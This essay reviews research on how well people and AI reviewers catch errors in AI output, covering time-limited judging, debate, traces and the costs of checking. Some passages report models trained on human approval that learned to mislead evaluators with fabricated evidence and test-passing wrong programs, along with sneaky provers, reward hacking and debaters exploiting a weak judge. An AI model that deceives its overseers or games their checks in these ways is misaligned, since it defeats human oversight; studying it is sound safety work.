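The reviewers in the last column succeed or fail independently on any given defect, but their misses coincide because some defects are harder to find than others. If one reviewer misses defect i with probability mᵢ, then k independent reviewers all miss it with probability mᵢᵏ. The average of mᵢᵏ over all the defects is never smaller than the kth power of the average mᵢ. For two or more reviewers, it is larger whenever the defects vary in difficulty, so the first column is the best case.

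Repetition works much better for randomised algorithms such as Freivalds' test of a matrix product. Each run uses fresh random choices and has at least a one-half chance of exposing any wrong product, however cleverly someone chose it. A reviewer's 60% is an average over many defects, so it guarantees nothing about any particular defect, least of all one that a capable system has selected because people tend to miss it.

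In the study by Braz and colleagues, the negative-number flaw was much harder to find than the SQL injection. At the rates from the first review, three independent developers would all miss the SQL injection about 4% of the time and the negative-number flaw about 49% of the time. It would take 5 developers to bring the chance of missing the SQL injection below 1%, and 20 to bring the chance of missing the negative-number flaw below 1%.

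Asking the same person to look again is less effective than asking someone new. Of the 80 developers who missed their flaw at first, 20 found it on the second look, after the researchers warned them. At the first-round rates, about 29 of 80 new developers reviewing the same copies would have found the flaw without any warning.

In a 1999 experiment, Raymond Panko had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If all the errors had been equally easy to find and the students had worked independently, the groups should have found 95%. We would expect about 83% if 16% of the errors were invisible to everyone. Groups may also have missed some errors that one member noticed but couldn't convince the others were real.

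People may do better to check separately and then combine their lists of errors. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals test a small program with seven different methods. The most effective methods, both in errors found and in cost, used pairs who tested the program independently and pooled their findings. Lawrence Votta later studied 50 design inspections in industry and found that only about 5% of the defects first came up in the meeting. In Fagan's process, where people prepare mainly to understand the code, meetings take almost half of the person-hours.

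Some missed errors are detectable, unlike the invisible defects in the table. The radiologists in the hospital study missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their normal work. In the later session, each of these 15 was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six. A second reader might well have caught those seven, unless the rarity of cancers affected that reader too.

Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. In their normal work, these radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases. If three such radiologists read every mammogram independently, and the hospital called back every woman flagged by at least one of them, it would miss only 2.7% of the cancers but call back 49% of the healthy women. If it called back only women flagged by at least two, it would miss 22% of the cancers and call back about 10% of the healthy women.

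## How well do people judge when their time is limited?

In most of the experiments so far, checkers decided when to stop. People who approve AI output all day may not have that choice. Researchers study their situation with *time-limited judging* experiments, in which people must decide whether an output is correct before a fixed deadline.

Researchers choose questions whose answers they already know. They give each judge a limited time to assess a proposed answer, or two competing answers, sometimes with help such as an argument or a debate. They then compare the accuracy of judges who got different kinds of help. In most of these experiments, about half of the proposed answers are wrong, so a judge who guesses is right about half the time.

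Researchers also use the deadline to imitate a judge who is weaker than the system under review. To score the judges, researchers need questions that someone can answer, but a careful judge could work out those answers without the system. A short deadline prevents that. It is an imperfect substitute for lower ability, because more time would help a hurried judge but might not help a less able one.

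### Questions that hurried readers get wrong

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) published 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words, and many later experiments use them. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming or searching for a phrase, so they tested each one on five people with limited time. These people read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds with the text and 5 more seconds to answer. About half of the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the five answered wrongly but people who had read the whole text agreed on an answer.

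The hurried readers answered ten questions per task, one of them an easy attention check, and earned 20 cents per correct answer. Their average bonus was $1.03, so they got about five of the ten right, where guessing would give two or three. Without a deadline, people needed 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer 20 questions about it. A majority vote of three new readers matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

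These figures aren't exactly comparable, because one describes individuals and the other a vote of three. The answer key is also a majority vote, so 93.5% measures how much careful readers agree with each other. Still, the gap of about 40 points is larger than any effect of arguments or debates in the experiments below.

### Arguments for both answers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept two options for each question, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. They hired 14 writers to argue for each option in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations from the text. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the options after at most 90 seconds with the text. Some saw only the text, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments.

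Quotations helped workers answer more accurately, but adding arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the text alone, 73% with quotations, and 72% with quotations and arguments. Every argument for the right answer appeared next to one for the wrong answer, and nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to ignore the arguments.

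The writers had worked separately, so they couldn't rebut each other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They tested 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement and the option to abstain. Judges who saw only quotations were right on 75% of questions and wrong on 17%. Those who also read both rounds of arguments were right on 72% and wrong on 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

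In another version, the judges' pay favoured abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to about 13%, with or without arguments, and judges abstained on about a fifth of the questions. Letting judges abstain therefore reduced errors more than the arguments did, but someone else would have to deal with the undecided questions.

### Training a model on human approval

People wrote the arguments in these experiments, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied arguments and programs written by language models that had learned from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

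For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that could choose one of two options and argue for it. They trained it with one of two reward models. The general one was based on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different chatbots. The task-specific one was based on people's verdicts, made without a deadline, on arguments about the same kind of question.

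The programming experiment used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder. In a pilot study, students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves. The experiment therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

Wen and colleagues then compared the models before and after this training, using 250 questions per task and 150 hours of human work. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to study each question, the text and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

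The table gives the share of verdicts that were wrong and the false acceptance rate, before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance rate | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

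After training, people approved more of the model's output, but the output was hardly more often correct. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't depend on a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts ended up less accurate than chance. The scoring may explain part of this, because it counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an unsure evaluator was marked wrong whenever the model was right.

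The evaluators were no less careful after the model was trained than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases. The students who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

On reading questions, the model still made up evidence after training, but the evidence was more believable and its arguments contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so students relied more on tests. Many wrong programs passed every test the student wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the problem's full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the student's first test.

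As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models for correctness using the answer key and the full tests. The models then answered correctly more often, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward signal, not from reinforcement learning in general.

People with no deadline supplied the verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model, but the false acceptance rate still rose by 24 points, about as much as with the general reward model. However, the evaluators in the final test had only three minutes.

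The result for programs is less certain than the others because it comes from ten evaluators and has a p-value of 0.049. The models were also small. A stronger model can often win approval by being right, so approval and correctness may rise together on tasks it can do. The risk that evaluators approve wrong answers is greater on tasks near the limit of its ability, where a convincing answer may be easier to produce than a correct one.

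### Training a model to be easy to check

Researchers can also train a model to produce work that people find easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. They tested whether solutions that a much smaller model can check are also easier for people with limited time to check.

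A model trained with rewards only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the ones the model wrote before training. The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models together. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger prover learned to play two roles. Both roles earned reward for convincing the verifier, the helpful one with correct solutions and the sneaky one with wrong solutions. In each new round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the prover against it.

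To measure the effect on people, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 judges and gave them 45 seconds per solution. The judges saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and gave 15,983 verdicts. From round to round, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model that learned only from correct answers, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

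The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues note that better settings might have fixed either failure.

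Kirchner and colleagues have weaker evidence about wrong solutions written to deceive. In a pilot study, ten people with a one-minute limit became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions from later rounds. But everyone saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. The guarantee is also weaker than that of an NP verifier, because they tested their verifiers only against the attacks they trained.

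Both experiments used models that are now old, and current models rarely fail grade-school problems. Later work on training for checkability has mostly used AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two results from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training models through debates reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. This made answers to maths problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. An AI judge can therefore be manipulated in the same kind of way as Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

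### Debate and critique with human judges

Parrish and colleagues let judges search the text themselves. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues instead hid the text from the judge and had two people who had read it argue for opposite answers, using quotations. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models as the debaters. Human judges, who had no deadline, were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help.

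The judges in these studies could learn about the text only from the debaters, so debate could help by supplying facts, even if the judges were no better at weighing arguments. Verified quotations also limited what a dishonest debater could invent, whereas Wen and colleagues' model could make up evidence.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one plausible but false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D printing of organs. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so the debate took a few minutes to read.

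Of the 92 judges in the debate group, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. Among the 80 people with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain after debate was statistically significant, but the judges had started below the 50% that guessing would give. Their final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups differed by about 9 points at the end, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The experiment shows that debates changed wrong opinions more often than right ones, but it is much weaker evidence that people can reliably pick the truth after reading one.

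Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by confidence, the accuracy of the combined verdict rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Of the judgements people made alone or before a group discussion, 61% were correct. Accuracy was 75% when judges rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher, but only 28% of the judgements met that threshold.

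An adviser can also criticise a piece of work instead of arguing for an answer. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes by a language model, people preferred the critic's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did.

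### Finding errors in an agent's record

Many AI systems now work as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps, such as visiting several websites to compare prices. They usually leave a *trace*, a record of what they did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how well traces help people find mistakes. All the participants worked at a large technology company, and most had some experience with agents.

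In the first study, people used Magentic-UI, an agent that controls a web browser, and could step in while it worked. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it guessed. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The researchers then tried three summaries of a finished task. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people rejected only 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of requirements and assumptions, they rejected 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this comparison is rough. People who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made that process most prominent.

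The last study compared the original trace with an improved display built around the checklist. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They were right 73% of the time with the original trace and 77% with the improved display.

This small difference comes from people rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of verdict imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, a false acceptance rate of 46%. They also rejected two correct answers with the original trace and none with the improved display. With the improved display, people rejected wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were more confident when they wrongly approved an answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

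Time doesn't seem to explain the missed errors. With the original trace, people spent 252 seconds on average before approving a wrong answer, nearly as long as they spent before rejecting one. They could use a browser, and many redid the task. For those people, checking was about as much work as doing the task by hand.

### Results side by side

The accuracy figures in this table depend on the questions, the judges and the type of help, as well as the time limit. "Answer key" means the majority view of people who had read the whole text.

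| Study | Time allowed | Judges | Task | Accuracy | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds | crowd workers, five per question | reading, four options | about 50% | answer key |
| Pang and colleagues | no limit | vote of three readers | reading, four options | 93.5% | answer key |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 194 crowd workers | reading, two options | 73% with quotations, 72% with arguments as well | answer key |
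| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 5 minutes | 16 selected judges | reading, two options or abstain | 75% with quotations, 72% with arguments as well | answer key |
| Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | 35 evaluators | a model's answer and argument | 57% to 59% before RLHF, 42% to 52% after | answer key |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 minutes | 10 students | a model's program | 69% before RLHF, 54% after | full set of tests |
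| Kirchner and colleagues | 45 seconds | 75 paid judges | a model's maths solution | rose with checkability training | known numerical answer |
| Khan and colleagues | no limit | people who couldn't see the text | reading, two options | 60% without help, 88% after debate | answer key |
| Carro and colleagues | a few minutes' reading | 92 people in the debate group | two statements about technology | 41% before debate, 58% after | statements from specialist sources |
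| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 5 minutes, not enforced | 12 employees | an agent's answer | 73% to 77% | benchmark answers |

For the one-round study, the table covers the half of the questions described earlier. Carro and colleagues based their own statements on sources such as NASA, and no outside expert checked them.

### Accuracy against time

Only two of these studies varied the time limit, so the others can't show how accuracy changes with time. Pang and colleagues compared 45 seconds with no limit. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds on an earlier group of judges in their one-round study, and accuracy was almost the same at each. Their two-round study allowed more time than the one-round study, but it also used better judges, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of time.

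Time can still matter. At 250 words a minute, someone can read about 500 words in two minutes, or a tenth of a typical story. At all three limits, judges could only search the text for relevant passages. The large gain that Pang and colleagues found must appear somewhere between two minutes and the hour or so that careful readers spent on a text and its questions, but these experiments don't show where.

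Many judges also stopped before their time ran out. In the one-round study, half the workers who saw quotations answered within 54 seconds. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a correct answer, which rewards speed. At those rates, someone who answers in one minute and is right 70% of the time earns about $26 an hour, while someone who takes two minutes and is right 80% of the time earns about $14. An employer who pays reviewers by the item, or counts the items they finish, gives them the same reason to hurry.

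A single deadline can't distinguish between a task that needs more time and one that the judge can't do. Suppose that accuracy on a yes-or-no question rises with time t like this:

*accuracy = 50% + (c − 50%) · (1 − e^(−t/τ))*

Here c is the judge's accuracy with unlimited time, and τ sets how slowly they approach it. Suppose one judge has a c of 95% and a τ of 10 minutes, while another has a c of 62% and a τ of 1 minute. After 3 minutes, their accuracies are about 62% and 61%, so they would be hard to tell apart in a 3-minute experiment. After half an hour, their accuracies are about 93% and 62%.

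Results from short deadlines can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well people judge longer work. The reading questions exaggerate the difficulty, because anyone who reads the text can answer most of them. But many professional tasks have no text that settles the answer, and more time doesn't guarantee success. Basili and Selby's professionals spent almost three hours on each short program and still missed half of the faults.

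Long tasks could also be harder to check because reviewers have more context to learn and because errors may be rarer than in these experiments, where about half of the answers were usually wrong. A system that learns from reviewers' verdicts can also adapt to a longer check. Wen and colleagues' students wrote a handful of tests in ten minutes, while the full test sets averaged 34 tests. Students could write more in an hour, but a model rewarded for passing those tests could learn to pass them while failing others.

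Researchers could measure this directly by giving people hours-long tasks with known errors and randomly assigning the deadlines. Estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 judgements at each deadline, so testing deadlines of half an hour, one, two and four hours could take up to 2,880 person-hours. That is about 19 times the human work in Wen and colleagues' study.

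## How much checking is worth its cost?

A reviewer with no deadline still has to decide when to stop. They find fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before, so at some point another minute is no longer worthwhile. The independent researcher Lijo works out when that happens by treating checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there.

### Checking as a search

The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out a theory of search in a 1946 report for the US Navy. Suppose an observer searches steadily but gets no better idea of where the target is as time passes. If the target is there, the observer has the same chance of finding it in each minute if they haven't found it already, so the chance of still having missed it shrinks exponentially.

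Lijo applies this to a reviewer reading a draft. If a defect takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

*chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)*

When κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding the defect within 3.5 minutes, a 90% chance within 11.5 minutes and a 99% chance within 23 minutes.

Let q be the chance that the draft contains a defect. Repairing a defect takes R minutes. If it escapes, somebody loses c minutes to it later, where c > R. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an unnoticed defect is q·e^(−V/κ). If it does, one more minute of checking has about a 1/κ chance of finding the defect, which would save c − R minutes. The next minute therefore saves q·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ minutes on average.

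The reviewer should continue while this is more than one minute and stop when it equals one. At that point, the chance of an unnoticed defect has fallen to κ/(c − R), which Lijo calls q†. Solving for V gives:

*best checking time = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)*

If q is already below q†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the reviewer should not check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes, and c, the loss from an escaped defect, is 600 minutes, or ten hours. This makes q† 5/590, or about 0.85%. The last two columns of the table show the total minutes spent on checking and repairs plus the expected loss from escaped defects.

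| Error rate of the draft | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect | Total cost with the best check | Total cost with no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 25.8 min | 180 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 11.6 min | 18 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.3% | none | 0.3% | 1.8 min | 1.8 min |

If an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but the same share of drafts goes out with a defect. The reviewer stops checking once the remaining chance of a defect is 0.85%, and reaches that point sooner with a better draft. The share of defective drafts that go out falls only when the system's error rate is below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer doesn't check drafts at all and every defect goes out.

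The reviewer in the table also catches a smaller share of defects as they become rarer, about 92% at an error rate of 10% and 15% at 1%. The low-prevalence effect makes people miss a larger share of rare defects too, but the reviewer here is attentive and has less reason to look.

If sources or tests make drafts easier to check and halve κ to 2.5 minutes, q† falls to 0.42%, so half as many defects escape. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 at a 10% error rate, but rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 at a 1% error rate, because checking was barely worthwhile there before.

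The best checking time rises surprisingly little when escaped defects do more harm. If an escaped defect wastes a hundred hours instead of ten, the best check of a draft with a 10% error rate only doubles in length, to about 24 minutes, and lets through a tenth as many defects.

In 1957 Koopman also worked out how to divide search effort between several places. A searcher should look only where the target is likely enough to be, and should leave every searched place equally likely to hold a missed target. Suppose a report has three sections with error rates of 10%, 2% and 0.5%, with the other numbers as before. The reviewer should spend 12.3 minutes on the first section, 4.3 on the second and none on the third, which leaves an average of 2.2 defects per 100 reports. Spreading the same 16.6 minutes evenly would leave 4.1.

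### The cost of misjudging the error rate

The formula requires a value for q, which reviewers often have to guess. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%. They check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and make fewer repairs, which saves about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%, and the extra defects add 46 minutes per draft on average, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

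A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as both the true and the believed rates are high enough to justify some checking. A reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% when it is 5% doesn't check at all and loses about 16 minutes per draft.

A reviewer loses less from too much suspicion than from too much trust. A reviewer who believes every draft has a defect, when only 10% do, checks for almost 24 minutes and loses 7 minutes overall. Too much trust can also be hard to correct, because a reviewer who never checks gets no evidence that the drafts are worse than expected.

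Reviewers can also check too little because someone else has to deal with the errors. If an escaped defect takes up 600 minutes and reviewers expect to spend only 60 of them, their own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. At a 10% error rate, they save time by not checking, and their employer loses about 42 minutes per draft.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, study this conflict in a similar model. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, and the same exponential curve can describe detection. They prove that a tiny difference in checking ability can change the worker's best choice, for example from checked delegation to no delegation. This happens because the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so it is best to delegate either all of them or none. Some workers then delegate more than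 is best for the employer, even though they have judged the AI's reliability correctly. Under some conditions, a better AI system makes this worse.

### Proving that no check is needed

Reviewers can skip checking only after establishing that q is below q†. If they audit k drafts and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. Getting this bound below 0.85% requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no defects in any of them. If an escaped defect loses a hundred hours, the required number of drafts rises to about 3,600.

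A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, less than a quarter of the threshold, has only about a 49% chance of passing this test by producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The calculation also assumes that auditors find every defect. If they find only half, they need about 700 clean audits for the same assurance. The result applies only to the kind of task audited, and a new version of the system would need new audits.

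### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the theory with AI models as reviewers instead of people. The drafts were short financial briefs with nine figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

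When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup therefore caught more errors than the average lookup did.

Lijo then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it decide how much to check. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. Checking rose with the error rate, as the theory predicts, but in 96% of the reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything.

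In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the prompt, understating the error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors the reviewer missed. Adding a warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified but still checked nothing.

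The experiment supports the claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse. It could not test the more surprising prediction, that a better drafter leaves the escape rate unchanged, because nine lookups exhausted the search and caught every error. It also involved only one reviewer model, which had explicit prices that a person reviewing a colleague's report seldom has.

### How people respond to effort and stakes

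In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. They measured *overreliance*, their term for the false acceptance rate. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, whereas many researchers had attributed overreliance to fixed habits of thought.

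In one experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer on some mazes and 50 cents on others. They accepted fewer wrong answers on the 50-cent mazes. Higher pay corresponds to a larger c in the search model.

Other experiments varied how much effort checking took, which corresponds to κ. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route appeared as a highlighted line in the maze than when it appeared as a list of directions ("left, left, up"). In the version that made errors easiest to see, the line turned blue wherever the AI's route went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

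These results explain why giving people an AI's explanation often fails to reduce overreliance. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it gives people no new reason to check. But a maze route is unusually easy to verify, since one illegal step refutes it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the same finding to software, notes that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

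### Where the search model fits badly

The model assumes at most one defect per draft, but if defects are equally harmful and the reviewer finds each one independently, the formula still holds with the expected number of defects in place of q. The model leaves out false reports of defects and new defects introduced by repairs.

The shape of the detection curve matters more. Lijo tried two other curves. With both, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate was no longer constant. Over-trust still never made the work slower or better.

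The exponential curve also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any defect. Suppose 15% of defects are invisible to the reviewer, as in the earlier example of several reviewers. With the same costs, the best check then leaves a defect in about 2.3% of drafts at a 10% error rate and 1.0% at a 1% error rate. A better AI system would improve quality after all, because it makes fewer of the defects that the reviewer can't catch.

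Basili and Selby's experiment suggests that this matters. The professionals in it found about half of the 8.5 faults in an average program, which corresponds to a κ of about four hours. If each escaped fault led to ten hours of extra work, by the formula they should spend about twelve hours on each program, but people who spent more time than others did not find more faults. That could be because slower testers were also less able, or because the remaining faults were ones they would never have noticed.

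The cost of an escaped defect is often the least certain number in the calculation. Lijo suggests reporting the *break-even defect cost*, above which the time saved is no longer worth the extra errors, so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got the right answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without GPT-4. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-percentage-point increase in wrong answers gives a break-even cost of 47 minutes, so GPT-4 was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

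### Checking costs across an economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a related argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In their account, firms automate a task if having an AI system do it costs less than the wage of a person who could. They can afford to verify the task if verification costs less than a budget B, the most they would pay for safety on that task.

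The cost of automation falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verification is w·t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is how long mistakes take to appear, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, but it may take years to find out whether an investment was good. Experience makes checking quicker but also raises the wage. If a senior expert takes half as long and charges three times as much, checking costs 50% more.

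Cheaper computing therefore makes more tasks worth automating without making any of them cheaper to verify. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect firms to automate many of these tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear part of the damage. The same conflict arises with the reviewer who pays for only 60 of the 600 minutes.

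They model the resulting harm as (1 − τ)(1 − s)·L, where L is the amount of work AI does, s is the share of that work people can verify, and τ is how closely the systems do what people intend, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 tasks, a verifiable share of 40% and a τ of 0.95, the harm is equivalent to 30 bad tasks. If firms double the number of tasks, they must raise the verifiable share to 70% to keep the harm at 30.

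Experience can also decline, because people learn to check work partly by doing it, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future experts. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend on routine work, with no other training to replace it, eventually halves S and doubles the cost of verification at the same wage.

The two models can disagree about whether unchecked work is a problem. In Lijo's model, leaving a draft unchecked is the right decision if its error rate is below q† and the reviewer counts the full cost of an error that escapes review. Catalini and colleagues classify tasks by the cost of verifying them, regardless of how often the AI system gets each one wrong. A reliable system could therefore have many tasks in their Runaway Risk Zone and still do little harm, and their formula would reflect this only through a high τ.

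### Will checking stay expensive?

Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which AI eventually does every task that growth depends on, so growth follows computing power and human work becomes inessential. Catalini and colleagues reply that unverified AI work can consume resources without producing anything useful, so growth still depends on human verification. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a tool that makes human judgement more valuable. Catalini and colleagues object that someone who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred.

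The economist Tom Cunningham expects the cost of checking itself to fall. In *LLM verification* (2025), he predicted that documents would soon come with a list of properties that language models had verified, such as accurate facts and consistent reasoning. He thinks the models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them, in which case they would help most in fields where checking is expensive today. He also notes that cheap testing and a large supply of ideas make each other more valuable, since more ideas are of little use if testing each one costs too much.

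*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) takes a position between these. It treats verification cost as a limit on how much of their work firms will assemble from separate AI components, but predicts that the limit will weaken if verification is difficult only because nobody has invested in tools for it.

Catalini and colleagues' own formula allows for this, because better monitoring reduces t, the time it takes for mistakes to show. They also recommend investing in such tools. They mainly object to having AI check AI, because if the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, firms would count more of the work as verified while its real quality declined. The invisible 15% in the search model is a similar problem, since no amount of extra checking removes it.

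The choice of what to check also matters. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, discusses Catalini's claim that AI will take over measurable work first, and points out that programmers have long known that the number of lines they write is a poor measure of their productivity. A check that uses few resources but measures the wrong quantity has a low κ for the wrong defects.

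*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives some evidence that software can reduce the experts' share of the work. Its system, OSVerify, screens out invalid solutions before they reach human experts and tries to reject as few valid ones as possible. One step proposes errors and another confirms them. Its developers applied the system to mathematical papers and open conjectures, and human experts confirmed some of its findings.

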